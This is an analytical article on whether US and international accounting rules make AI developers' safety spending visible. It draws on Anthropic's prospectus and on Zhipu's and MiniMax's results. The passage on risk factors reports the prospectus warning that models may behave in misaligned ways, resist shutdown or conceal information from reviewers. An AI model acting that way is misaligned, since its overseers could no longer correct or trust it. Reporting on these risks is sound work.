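Outsiders who want more disclosure from Anthropic have mostly asked for something other than a safety spending figure. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to use its power to request further information, partly because this filing will set a precedent for other developers. Their first complaint is about payments between Anthropic and the cloud companies that finance it, distribute its models and sell it computing. They base their arguments on financial risk and the efficient use of capital, which the SEC is set up to consider. It would be harder to argue for a safety figure on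 those grounds.

### A purpose that Anthropic did single out

Companies often publish their own profit figure alongside the official one. SEC rules allow this if the company reconciles the two, which means stating the amount of each cost it removes. Anthropic's own figure, adjusted operating income, excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. For the first half of 2026 it was $1.62bn, compared with an official loss of $693m.

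In the third quarter the charitable part was large. Anthropic recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, and named them as one of two main reasons for its operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted margin of 15% once the company removes these charges and stock-based pay. The published amounts roughly reconcile:

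| Third quarter of 2026 | $bn |
| --- | ---: |
| Operating loss | −0.57 |
| Add back stock-based pay | 1.1 |
| Add back donation-matching charges | 2.0 |
| Adjusted operating income | about 2.5 |

Dividing $2.5bn by revenue of $16.96bn gives 15%.

Donation matching identifies a cost by its purpose rather than by department. The income statement alone would not have revealed the $2.0bn charge. The charge is bigger than the entire personnel line for the quarter, so it must be recorded elsewhere, probably among the $5.95bn of other expenses. Readers know the amount because management chose to explain it. Management can evidently publish a cost by purpose even when no rule names the category.

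The comparison with safety is limited, though, because matched donations are easier to separate from other expenses. The company matches what an employee gives, and the expense serves no other purpose, so no one has to decide what fraction of it was product development. Some of the money may go to charities that work on AI safety, but it would not count as safety spending here because the developer is not doing the work.

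Management also had a motive to remove the charge, because doing so turns a loss into a profit and helps investors see how the underlying business is doing. Removing safety spending would raise adjusted profit too, but under SEC staff guidance, a measure can be misleading if it excludes normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. Safety testing and misuse filters appear to be such costs. A company that presents safety as central to its business might also not want to label safety spending as an extra. A developer could still publish the amount without adjusting profit, but the amount would be hard to measure.

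### Safety in words and in figures

The prospectus discusses safety at length in prose. Its cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording was the same on 26 October and 17 November, while the number of shares and the price range were blank on the first date and filled in by the second. Delaware law requires such a company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but the board chooses the measures, which need not include spending.

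Risk factors take up 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages, by Parekh's count. A summary lists 18 main risks, including that models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Anthropic warns that models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that human reviewers may not keep up with autonomous systems. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it decides what safeguards more capable models need. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. If Anthropic reaches it, the cost of any further safeguards will be included in the same computing and personnel lines as its other spending.

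In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes this material. He thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The last point is partly about money, but the reported expense lines can't help settle it, just as they couldn't distinguish Developer A from Developer B.

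Anthropic gave figures for many other items. It estimated that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters, and it put its computing commitments at roughly $895.4bn. Both figures help investors predict cash flows.

In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7bn and $2.3bn of the $33.2bn total. Of the prospectus figures that analysts have reported, this is the closest to a safety figure, though only part of it concerns safety because it includes purely commercial breaches as well as dangerous uses. It also suggests how much revenue stricter enforcement could put at risk.

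If Anthropic shut those customers out, the lost sales might be among the largest costs of its safety policies, but no expense line would include them because accounts don't record sales that a company turns away. Sales lost by delaying a release to add safeguards would be missing too. Franzen reports that certain agreements with outside evaluators expose Anthropic to unlimited liability for specified claims by third parties, but under US GAAP a company generally records an expense for such a claim only once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount.

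## The expense breakdowns that become mandatory in 2027

Investors across industries have complained for years that layouts like OpenAI's and Anthropic's each leave out costs they want to see. In 2024 both standard-setters responded with rules that take effect in 2027. The FASB issued ASU 2024-03, which amends US GAAP, and the IASB issued IFRS 18. Under both, a company that reports by function will have to show how much of each line went on pay and depreciation. Neither rule's required categories include safety or any other purpose.

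### The US rule

The FASB's amendment, *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), applies to "public business entities", which are broadly companies that file accounts with the SEC or have securities traded on a market. The board left out private companies, partly because their investors and lenders generally want less detail. The rule therefore covers Anthropic, and it will cover OpenAI if it goes public.

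The expense breakdowns become mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026. A company that reports on a calendar year will first include them in its annual report for 2027, due in early 2028, and then in quarterly reports from the first quarter of 2028. Companies may start early. They don't have to rework figures for earlier years, so many of the first tables may show only 2027.

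The income statement itself does not change. In the notes, the company checks whether each expense line contains any of five kinds of cost:

- purchases of inventory
- employee compensation
- depreciation
- amortisation of intangible assets
- depletion and similar charges from extracting oil, gas or minerals

If an expense line contains any of these categories, the company breaks it down in a table, with one further amount for everything else. It must describe in words the kinds of expense in that remainder, with more detail where the amount is more significant. Some figures that other rules already require, such as impairment losses, go in the same table. Companies may use reasonable estimates throughout and leave out immaterial items.

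Employee compensation includes salaries, bonuses, share awards, pensions and medical benefits, but not payments to contractors. Some companies asked to include contractors, because management thinks of the workforce as a whole. Investors objected that this would make companies harder to compare, and the FASB kept contractor payments out of the category.

### The invented developer under the new rule

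The invented developer has $10,000m of expenses, which it reports by function. Suppose that $1,550m of its $6,500m of computing is depreciation on its own servers, and the rest is cloud capacity that it rents as a service. It has no inventory, no intangible assets and no other depreciation. Its note would contain these figures:

| $m | Research and development | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing | General and administrative |
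| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Employee compensation | 1,500 | 300 | 550 | 350 |
| Depreciation | 800 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Other items, described in words | 2,700 | 2,450 | 350 | 250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,500 | 900 | 600 |

Outsiders learn for the first time that research staff cost $1,500m. This includes $200m for safety researchers, but the total would be the same if the company moved all of them to product work at the same salaries. The $150m of computing for their experiments is somewhere in the $800m of depreciation and the $2,700m of other items. Across the company, other items come to $5,750m, so the company describes more than half of its expenses only in words.

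The table does improve outside estimates of safety pay. Suppose the developer says it has 2,000 research staff, and someone counts 260 safety researchers from public profiles. Average research pay is then $750,000, so the estimate for total safety researcher pay is about $195m, close to the true $200m. This is more precise than an estimate based on the company-wide average available for Anthropic, which mixes researchers with sales and office staff.

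The estimate leaves out contractors, however. The developer pays its abuse reviewers $80m. If it hired an outside firm to do the same work for the same price, compensation in cost of revenue would fall from $300m to $220m and other items would rise by $80m. A reader might take this for a cut in staff who protect users, although the amount of reviewing had not changed.

### Rented and owned computers

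Computing is the largest cost at most AI developers, yet it is not one of the five categories. Whether it gets a figure depends on how the developer obtains it. Take two companies that do identical research with $3,400m of computing each, and assume for simplicity that owning and renting cost the same:

| Research and development, $m | Owns its servers | Rents cloud capacity |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
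| Employee compensation | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Depreciation | 3,400 | 0 |
| Other items | 100 | 3,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A real owner would also pay for electricity, which belongs in other items, and for technicians, who belong in compensation.

Under US GAAP, a computing contract counts as a lease if it gives the customer the right to control an identified asset for a period. A contract that reserves particular racks of servers for one developer might qualify, but ordinary cloud services generally don't, because the provider decides which machines do the work. If the contract is a finance lease, which is close to a purchase, the yearly charge for the leased asset appears with depreciation or amortisation. If it is an operating lease, the cost has its own row only when all of the company's operating lease cost is in one expense line. Office rent is part of that cost, so a developer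 that leases both offices and servers will seldom meet this condition. In the FASB's worked example, a manufacturer has lease costs in two expense lines and leaves both in other items. Readers can find the company-wide lease cost elsewhere in the notes, but not how much of it went to research.

The difference could matter if both companies publicly promised to devote 5% of their research computing to safety. A reader could calculate from the owner's depreciation that its share is $170m. The renter might disclose only that its $3,500m of other items consists "primarily" of cloud computing. If "primarily" means more than half, the renter's safety computing could be between about $88m and $175m.

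The rule adds less for companies that already report expenses by nature. An expense line made up entirely of employee compensation needs no further split, and Anthropic's personnel line may qualify. If Anthropic's computing line includes depreciation on servers, the company will have to show that amount. The rule divides only the lines a company already reports, so it won't require Anthropic to show how much of its personnel or computing costs went to research.

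### The choice and the note in IFRS 18

A company using IFRS 18 cannot choose freely between function, nature and a mixture. The IASB lists four things to consider:

- which lines tell investors most about what drives profit
- how management runs the business and reports internally
- what other companies in the industry do
- whether dividing a cost among functions would be arbitrary

A company must present a cost by nature if dividing it among functions would be so arbitrary that the line items would not faithfully represent those functions. A developer whose chips switch constantly between training and serving customers might have to present its computing costs this way, although good usage records would weaken the case for doing so.

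The same test limits how far a developer could present safety as a separate function. The pay of a separate safety team would be easy to assign to a safety line, but the developer could not include an arbitrary share of a training run that had several aims. The line would therefore probably understate total safety spending.

A company that presents any operating expense line by function must also disclose, in a note, company-wide totals for depreciation, amortisation, employee benefits, impairment losses and inventory write-downs, and how much of each total is in each operating line. It must also describe the kinds of expense each function line includes. IAS 1, which IFRS 18 replaces, already required companies reporting by function to disclose depreciation, amortisation and employee benefits, but not which lines contained them.

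If the invented developer followed IFRS, its note would show the same $1,500m of research pay and $800m of research depreciation, and a reader could find the remaining $2,700m by subtraction. Leased servers would be easier to see than under US rules, because companies using IFRS account for most leases longer than a year much like purchases, and the note's depreciation total includes leased assets. Cloud services that are not leases get no figure in either system. The IASB does not require the note in interim reports, while US companies will have to update their tables every quarter.

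### Whether IFRS already requires a safety figure

IFRS 18 has a general rule that could require more detail than its listed categories. A company must group items that share characteristics, separate those that do not, and disclose the separate amounts when the information is material. A single difference can be enough to require separate disclosure of material information. The IASB's examples of characteristics include nature, function, size, how often a cost recurs, the uncertainty of its outcome and the regulatory environment. Purpose is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

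IAS 1 had a narrower version of this duty, which required companies to present separately "items of a dissimilar nature or function unless they are immaterial". An investor who wanted a separate figure for safety spending would have had to argue that safety was a separate function. Under IFRS 18, the investor could also argue that safety research differs from other research because a regulator requires some of it, or because it will continue even if the company cuts back on new products.

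On a plain reading, an exemption in IFRS 18 does not defeat this argument. A company that provides the note does not have to break down its function lines any further by nature, so a developer need not state how much rented computing its research line contains, however large the amount. But safety research is not a cost by nature, since it includes pay, computing and outside fees, so the exemption does not seem to cover a split of research into safety and other work.

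Materiality is a much larger obstacle. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Dividing $5,000m of research into $350m for safety and $4,650m for everything else would improve a forecast only if the two parts behaved differently, and usually they would not, because staff and computing cost much the same for safety research as for other research. The IASB's examples of items that might need separating are mostly irregular events, such as restructurings, disposals of property and litigation settlements. A lawsuit settlement over harm from a model could therefore be listed separately more readily than spending to prevent that harm.

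The argument becomes stronger if sales depend on safety work. If a law barred a developer from releasing models until they had passed costly tests, investors would want to know the cost and whether it was rising. A company that tells investors that customers choose it for its safety record would also find it harder to argue that its safety spending is immaterial. However, management still makes the judgement, and the IASB replaced IAS 1 partly because companies sometimes poorly applied its rules on separating items, for example by reporting large "other expenses" with no explanation. The general duty probably does not require most developers to disclose a safety figure today, though it gives investors a reasonable basis for asking for one.

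They cannot use it against companies that follow US GAAP. In 2022 the FASB considered a similar general principle for splitting expenses, modelled on the one it applies to revenue. Companies said they would struggle to apply it without extensive guidance, and some investors feared that the results would not be comparable. The board chose a fixed list of expenses instead.

### What investors and companies asked for

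US investors asked for more detail on companies' performance in public consultations in 2016 and 2021, and in 2021 they asked specifically about cost of sales and administrative expenses. Some also wanted to know what companies pay their staff. The FASB published a draft rule in July 2023, received 80 comment letters and held a discussion with 25 outside participants that December. Investors strongly supported the draft, though some wanted every function's expenses split completely by nature, and others wanted additional categories such as energy or the effects of exchange rates.

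Companies mostly worried about cost. Their systems often did not record which types of expense had ended up in each function, especially after transfers between departments or an acquisition. Some also told the board that investors rarely asked for such detail. Many suggested publishing only company-wide totals, or whatever breakdown management already used internally.

The FASB had studied that internal approach several years earlier. Of the alternatives, it would have been the most likely to produce a safety figure, at least at a developer whose managers reviewed one. But the board found that some managers looked at little more than the company already published. Others divided costs for reasons unrelated to forecasting cash flows, which the board considered a drawback. The board also worried that breakdowns would differ between companies and could change from year to year.

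Some board members wanted companies to break down the remainder in figures once it passed a certain size. A developer that rents its computers would then probably have had to disclose how much it spends on cloud computing. The board rejected the idea because companies said it would amount to the full breakdown they had already called too expensive.

The IASB heard similar complaints. It received 216 letters on its 2019 draft, and 50 companies tested the proposals on their own accounts. The companies applied most of the new subtotals easily but found the disclosures about operating expenses hard to apply.

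The FASB's summary of its consultation mentions no request for categories such as safety, though an individual letter may have contained one. The board uses the word "purpose" to mean what accountants call function, such as whether pay is for serving customers or for research. It says that even with categories this broad, deciding why a company incurred a cost is subjective and can take significant judgement. Separating safety research from other research would usually take more judgement.

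Yet the FASB accepted a subjective category when investors wanted it. ASU 2024-03 also requires every company to disclose its total selling expenses, which investors like to forecast separately because they tend to move with revenue. The FASB decided not to define selling expenses. Each company writes its own definition, publishes it once a year, and restates earlier figures if the definition changes, unless that is impracticable. A requirement to report safety spending could work the same way. Developers would use different definitions, but readers could see what each one covered. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore a weaker objection to a safety figure than the lack of investor demand.

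US non-profits must already disclose more than either new rule requires. They must show all their expenses by function and by nature together, and their functions include their major programmes. A non-profit with a major programme to test AI models for dangerous abilities would have to report what the programme cost and how much of that was salaries. A listed company that did the same tests could include the cost in research and development.

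## Zhipu, MiniMax and the international rule on development costs

The notes that become mandatory in 2027 break down costs that a company has already charged against profit. A developer that uses IFRS may have to charge some of its costs in later years instead. US companies expense most research and development straight away, apart from certain software costs. Under IFRS, a company has to expense research but capitalise development once it meets six conditions. The date it meets them affects how much research and development expense it reports and where the cost of safety testing appears in its accounts.

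Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, follow IFRS. Unlike OpenAI, they publish their own accounts.

### The two phases and the six conditions

The rule comes from the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), which covers assets without physical substance, such as software and patents. It defines development much as ASC 730 does, but research under IAS 38 does not have to aim at a new or better product.

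A company divides each internal project into a research phase and a development phase. The research phase includes looking for alternatives and choosing among them. The company expenses all spending in this phase because it cannot yet show that it has an asset likely to earn money. The development phase covers work on the chosen alternative, including building and testing prototypes and models before use. If the company cannot tell the two phases apart, it treats the whole project as research.

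Development costs become an asset from the date on which the company can demonstrate all of the following:

1. Completing the asset is technically feasible.
2. The company intends to complete it and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably bring economic benefits, and the company can show how.
5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish.
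6. The company can measure the asset's cost reliably.

The company must capitalise costs from that date, but management judges when the conditions have been met. Costs already expensed can never become part of the asset. In the IASB's example, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process in one year, and the process first meets the conditions on 1 December. The company records the 100 spent from that date as an asset. The 900 spent earlier remains an expense, even if the process succeeds.

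### A frontier model against the six conditions

IAS 38 has no guidance on AI models, so the assessments below are inferences from its wording. The "main run" is the long, expensive stage of training that produces the basic model.

| Condition | Before the main run | During the run | After the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technically feasible | Doubtful, since small experiments may not predict the full model | More likely, but the run can still disappoint | Largely shown |
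| Intends to finish and use or sell | Often, though the design may change | Yes, given the money committed | Yes, and internal use counts |
| Able to use or sell | Hard to show | Hard to show before release tests | Yes, once the model passes them |
| Probable benefits | Weak evidence | Arguable from sales of earlier models | Stronger, though rivals may soon undercut it |
| Resources to finish | Depends on funding and chips | Usually | Yes, since little work remains |
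| Reliable cost | Poor, since experiments serve several models | Good, since usage logs record the run | Good for final training and tests |

A cautious company would probably conclude that it met all six conditions only after the main training run. It would therefore expense the early experiments and the run itself, and capitalise only the final training, testing and preparation for release. A more confident company might conclude that it met the conditions at the start of the run.

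Spending after a model's release would rarely qualify for capitalisation, because the IASB expects most later spending to maintain the benefits of an existing asset instead of creating a new one. The IASB also says software often has a short useful life because technology changes quickly. If a new model replaces the old one within a year, capitalising the old one's development costs delays the expense by only months.

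### What the two companies report

Zhipu, a Beijing company, makes the GLM models. It listed under the registered name Knowledge Atlas Technology and had become Z.AI Co., Ltd. by the time of its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its accounts comply with IFRS, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Research and development expense was RMB3,180m in 2025 (about $470m at mid-2026 exchange rates), roughly 70% of operating expenses and more than four times revenue. The same expense was RMB84.4m in 2022, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025).

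MiniMax, which makes the video service Hailuo AI, listed a day after Zhipu. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) follows IAS 34, the IFRS standard for interim reports, and shows research and development expense of $296.9m, up from $124.3m a year earlier. The half-year figure exceeds the $252.8m that Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Income Statement* (2026) gives for all of 2025.

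Zhipu's expense for the same half-year was close to MiniMax's. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* puts it at $317m, and The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* (2026) puts it at RMB2.1bn.

Neither results announcement divides research expense into staff and computing costs. Zhipu attributes its 2025 increase to both but gives no amounts, and MiniMax attributes its increase mainly to cloud services for training. However, each company discloses total pay across all departments, which sets an upper limit on the pay included in research expense.

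| | Zhipu, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | RMB724m | $117m |
| Research and development expense | RMB3,180m | $297m |
| Pay of all employees | RMB1,363m | $69m |
| Research expense that cannot have been pay | at least RMB1,817m | at least $228m |
| As a share of research expense | at least 57% | at least 77% |
| Intangible assets at period end, without goodwill | RMB51m | none listed |

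These minimums assume that every employee worked in research, so the true amounts must be higher. GMT8 Press reports that research staff made up 74% of Zhipu's personnel. If they earned the company's average pay, they would have cost about RMB1,010m, a little under a third of research expense. Computing presumably accounted for most of the rest.

From 2027, IFRS 18 will require an exact figure for research pay, which will replace this estimate. Knowledge Atlas Technology does not plan to adopt the standard early. The new disclosures will give less detail about computing costs. MiniMax's depreciation across the whole company was only $3.3m in the half-year, so at least $225m of its research expense was neither pay nor depreciation.

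### Whether they capitalise training

Neither results announcement sets out a policy on development costs, but the balance sheets suggest both companies expense nearly all their training costs. MiniMax lists no intangible assets at the end of December 2025 or June 2026. Zhipu had RMB51.0m of intangible assets at the end of 2025, almost the same as a year earlier. Even if all of that were capitalised training costs, it would equal only 1.6% of its 2025 research expense. Zhipu could have capitalised much more during the year only if it had also written nearly all of it off by December.

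The fourth condition may explain this. To show that a model will probably bring economic benefits, a company uses the principles of impairment testing, which checks whether an asset is still worth the amount in the accounts. MiniMax's gross profit for the first half of 2026 was $20.8m. If it had capitalised $150m of training costs, it would have needed to show that the models would earn at least that much over their useful lives, after running costs. At the first-half rate, two years of gross profit would come to $83m. MiniMax could point out that its gross profit had grown more than fivefold in a year, but the IASB tells companies to give more weight to external evidence than to their own.

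Short product cycles make it harder to justify capitalising development costs. In its 2025 results, Zhipu described "high-frequency iteration" from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5. By its next half-year results it was promoting GLM-5.3, as Constellation Research noted.

### Safety and other purposes in their figures

Neither results announcement gives a figure for safety spending. MiniMax's four main expense lines totalled $450m in the first half of 2026, so it could have spent anything from zero to that amount on safety. Its safety staff could have cost at most $68.9m. In its summary of principal risks, Zhipu lists stricter regulation of AI but not harm caused by its models.

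A company can report a cost by purpose even when it is tiny next to research expense. Zhipu and MiniMax both do this for the expense of listing on the stock exchange, which was $5.7m for MiniMax in the first half of 2026 and RMB40.6m for Zhipu in 2025. Each amount was under 2% of research expense for the same period. Both companies add it back when they calculate their adjusted losses, presumably because, unlike safety work, it will not recur.

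A Chinese tax deduction has made some research spending visible in company accounts. Companies can deduct an extra 100% of qualifying research costs from taxable income, and the tax note in Knowledge Atlas Technology's results shows an effect of RMB139.4m for 2025. A special deduction for safety research would give developers a reason to count what they spend on it, and the deduction's effect might then appear in the same note.

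Zhipu also published a breakdown by purpose of money it had not yet spent. It expected to raise about HK$4.17bn from its listing, and the financial website etnet lists the planned uses from the prospectus:

- 70% for research and development on general-purpose models
- 10% for improving its platform for selling access to models
- 10% for business partnerships and strategic investments
- 10% for working capital

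Safety research could fall under the first heading, but the list gives it no separate share. A prospectus includes such a list because investors buying new shares want to know how the company will use their money. The income statement later sorts the same money by function.

### How judgement affects comparisons

Zhipu and MiniMax are easy to compare partly because both seem to expense their training costs. Suppose instead that MiniMax had judged that it met all six conditions when its main training runs began, and that $150m of its research spending for the half-year came after that point. It would have reported $147m of research and development expense, less than half of Zhipu's $317m. It would also have recorded a $150m asset and charged it to profit over later periods. A reader who looked only at the expense line might think MiniMax did far less research, although its work would have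 been the same.

Two developers could have good reasons to choose different dates. One that trains a larger version of a proven design can show technical feasibility earlier than one that tries a new method. But a company about to raise money may also prefer an early date because capitalising reduces its current loss. An auditor would have few comparable cases to judge the choice against.

The disclosures required by IAS 38 let a reader undo much of the difference between IFRS and US accounts. A company must state its total research and development expense, as under US rules, and how much internal development added to its intangible assets that year. In the example, the two amounts add up to the original $297m. In later years, the reader would also have to subtract any amortisation of old projects from the expense. The company must say which line items include that amortisation.

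Capitalising can give outsiders more detail. If a single intangible asset is material, the company must describe it and disclose its carrying amount (its cost less amortisation and any write-downs), so a developer that capitalised a large model might have to publish a figure for that model alone. That figure would not separate out safety costs, and neither would a breakdown of research spending by model.

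### Safety research and safety testing

Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave as intended, and interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Both would normally stay in the research phase, because they seek new knowledge and a company can seldom show that a particular study will earn money.

Publishing the results creates a further obstacle. A company can capitalise only something it controls, meaning it can obtain the benefits and restrict others' access to them. A developer that publishes a method for detecting deception in models lets its competitors use it, so the developer would probably have no asset to record, even if the method made its own products safer.

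Safety testing of a particular model is closer to development. The cost of an internally created asset includes all costs directly attributable to making it work as management intends. If management intends to release a model only with working safeguards, the cost of building and testing them before release seems to qualify. Suppose a developer meets the six conditions on 1 August, then spends $20m testing the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in October. The developer adds the $20m to the model's recorded cost and charges it to the income statement gradually, as amortisation.

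This treatment becomes doubtful if the tests could stop the release. The developer may be unable to show that it can use or sell the model until it has the results. It would then meet the conditions only after the model passed, too late to capitalise the cost of the tests. A developer that considered a pass almost certain could start capitalising earlier. So if two companies run identical tests, the one more willing to cancel a release might report the higher research expense. Once the model is on sale, both would normally expense the cost of monitoring it for misuse.

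Companies would account for the tests in the same way if the law required them. In 2009 the committee that answers questions about IFRS considered the costs of complying with REACH, the European Union's regulation on evaluating and restricting chemicals. It declined to take up the issue because companies could already find the definitions and criteria they needed in IAS 38. In March 2025 it considered research and development programmes meant to cut a company's carbon emissions. It found no material differences in how companies accounted for such spending and again left the rules unchanged. Companies apply the same conditions to a project whether it aims to reduce pollution, meet a safety law or increase sales.

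### The IASB's review of intangible assets

The IASB began reviewing IAS 38 in April 2024. Its initial research included 30 outreach meetings and separate surveys of investors (71 responses) and other interested parties (203 responses). *Project update and input on initial streams* (2025), an IASB staff paper for a meeting that November, reports that many of those consulted thought the standard was out of date and that financial statements contained too little about intangible items.

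The changes with the strongest support were better disclosure and clearer rules for newer items such as cloud computing. The staff's examples of better disclosure include "more disaggregated information about expenses". Support for exploring whether companies should capitalise more was limited, so the review is unlikely to lead companies to put many more training runs on their balance sheets.

In May 2025 the board chose two areas to start with. The first uses cloud computing and agile software development, in which teams build and release software in short cycles, to test the definition of an intangible asset and some of the conditions for recording one. The second examines what investors want to know about intangible assets and related spending. The board would review the disclosure requirements later. The staff initially thought AI did not need its own test case. But agile development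 raises some of the same problems as AI, because a team that constantly updates its product has no clear point at which research ends and development begins.

The staff planned to work on possible solutions into the second half of 2026. The board could then assess whether it was ready to propose improvements or needed to do more work. Any new disclosure rule is therefore probably years away.

The review could produce a more detailed breakdown of research expense, but probably not one by purpose. The staff are studying investors' needs by sector and by type of intangible asset. A breakdown by type might separate spending on models from that on training data or ordinary software, and most safety work would be counted under models. The sector studies do give investors in AI developers a chance to ask for a safety figure, though they would have to explain how they would use it.

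Companies can add detail without waiting for the board. The staff read 24 companies' annual reports and found that a few South African companies separately disclosed cloud, computer or software spending in their notes on operating expenses. Zhipu and MiniMax could disclose their spending on research computing in the same way, probably using their cloud suppliers' bills.

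## When US rules turn a training run into an asset

IFRS applies the same six conditions to every internal project. US GAAP has several rules for software, and which one applies to a model depends on what the developer will do with it. Developers expense much of the cost of training under any of these rules, but a US developer sometimes has to record part of a training run as an asset. The cost of safety work can then appear in the income statement years later, under a different heading.

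### Which rule governs a model

Under US GAAP, companies account for an AI model as software. KPMG's *Software data costs* distinguishes four cases. The examples here are inferred from its descriptions.

| What the developer does with the software | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses it itself, or sells access to it only over the internet | ASC 350-40 | A chatbot that runs in the developer's data centres |
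| Sells or licenses it to customers | ASC 985-20 | A model that a bank installs on its own servers |
| Uses it in research and development | ASC 730 | A model trained to lie so that researchers can study deception |
| Builds it for someone else under a contract | ASC 340-40 | A model made to a government's order |

ASC 350-40 calls the first kind "internal-use software", in the sense that customers never receive a copy, though the name is confusing for a chatbot with millions of customers. Offering a phone app doesn't change this if the app does little or nothing without a connection to the developer's servers.

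A hosted model still falls under ASC 985-20 if a customer has the right to take a copy at any time without a significant penalty and could feasibly run it elsewhere, according to Kruger's *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP* (2026). According to Deloitte's *Accounting for the Development of Generative AI Software Products* (2024), software counts as internal-use only if the company has no substantive plan during development to market it externally. A developer that intends to license a model to banks would therefore seem to need to apply ASC 985-20, even if most customers will use the hosted version.

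### When capitalising starts

Under ASC 985-20, a company expenses everything it spends on a product until it establishes "technological feasibility". It then capitalises the remaining development costs until the product's general release, as long as it expects to recover them from sales. Kruger says companies usually establish feasibility with a product design and a working model, confirmed by testing. They can also use a detailed program design, but only after coding and testing have resolved any high-risk problems.

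Both routes usually come late in a project, so companies tend to capitalise very little. A "working model" of an AI product is presumably a trained one, so the main training run is already over. Only the final tuning and testing remain, and developers do much of their safety work on a model at this stage. The small part of the cost that becomes an asset could therefore contain an unusually large share of safety work.

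ASC 350-40 has no feasibility test. Under the version that most companies still use, capitalising starts once three things are true:

- the "preliminary project stage" is over
- management has authorised the project and committed the money
- the company will probably complete the software and use it as intended

A project is still in the preliminary stage while the company is choosing between projects, deciding what the software must do, or finding out whether the necessary technology exists. Capitalisation ends when the software is substantially complete and ready for use, after all substantial testing is finished. Safety tests before a release can therefore fall within the capitalisation period.

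These conditions allow a company to start capitalising costs earlier than ASC 985-20 does. A developer that had finished its small experiments, settled on a design and approved the budget could argue that it met all three on the day its main run began. Deloitte expects many AI projects to stay in the preliminary stage longer than other software projects, because the technology is new and serious problems can appear late. As under IFRS, a company that meets the conditions must capitalise the eligible costs.

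### The 2025 amendment and unproven technology

The FASB changed the test for internal-use software in September 2025 with amendment ASU 2025-06. The old guidance, from 1998, is based on a fixed sequence of stages, which fits poorly with the agile methods that most companies now use, according to KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025). The board had also considered a single rule for hosted and licensed software, but there was no consensus on what it should be.

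ASU 2025-06 removes the stages. Capitalising will start when management has committed the money and completion is probable, which US GAAP defines as "likely to occur". Completion is not probable while there is significant uncertainty about the development work. Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on the Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2025) sets out two signs of such uncertainty, and either is enough:

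- The software has technological innovations or "novel, unique, or unproven functions or features", and the company has not resolved the uncertainty about them through coding and testing.
- The company has not identified the software's significant performance requirements, or is still revising them substantially.

A large new model could easily show both signs. Its developer may not know which abilities the model will have until training is well advanced, and may change the targets along the way. In that case, the run resolves the uncertainty, and the developer expenses most of the run's cost. KPMG thinks a working version would generally resolve the uncertainty but is not essential. A developer whose small runs reliably predict the results of large ones could therefore argue for capitalizing costs earlier.

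The amendment doesn't specify whether a feature has to be new to the company or new to the world. In KPMG's view, a feature that a rival has already built can still be unproven for a company without access to the rival's expertise. But a company can't call a feature unproven merely because it has never built one like it. Two developers with similar models could reasonably reach different answers.

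Deloitte illustrates the amended test with an invented software company that adds an AI tool to its product to read customers' contracts and write an analysis of how to account for them. The chief executive approves the project in January. By the end of June the company has decided what the tool must do but has not shown that the tool can do it. By 30 September its specialists have written and tested enough code to show that it can. They then train the model until 15 December, and the company capitalises the cost of that training.

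The following January, the company approves an extension that uses the same logic for a related accounting question. Only routine coding, testing and model training remain, so it capitalises those costs from the date of approval. By the same reasoning, a developer that retrains a proven model to do one more task might capitalise nearly all the cost, including safety checks on the new task, but would still expense most of the cost of the first model to use a new method.

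Whether a developer can capitalise a cost also depends on what counts as a single "software project", a term the FASB chose not to define. KPMG generally looks at whether the company could release the software without waiting for other work to succeed. A misuse filter that works with any model might count as a separate project, so a developer could capitalise the filter while expensing the model it protects. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it would normally belong to the model's project.

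The FASB expects companies to expense more of the cost of hosted software as a result. The amendment takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, or 2028 for companies that report by calendar year. Companies can adopt it sooner.

One of the permitted ways to switch could keep some costs out of the income statement. Suppose a developer has capitalised $40m of safety testing on an unfinished model, and the project no longer qualifies under the new test. The developer can take the $40m off the balance sheet by reducing retained earnings (the accumulated profits it has kept), so the $40m would never appear as an expense in any year's income statement.

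### Which costs can enter the asset

The software rules list "training" among the costs that companies must expense, but the word there means teaching people to use new software. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, for example, mentions "employee training" alongside routine maintenance. If a developer builds a new system for detecting abuse, it expenses the cost of teaching its reviewers to use the system. The cost of training the model inside the system can still become an asset, because that is development work.

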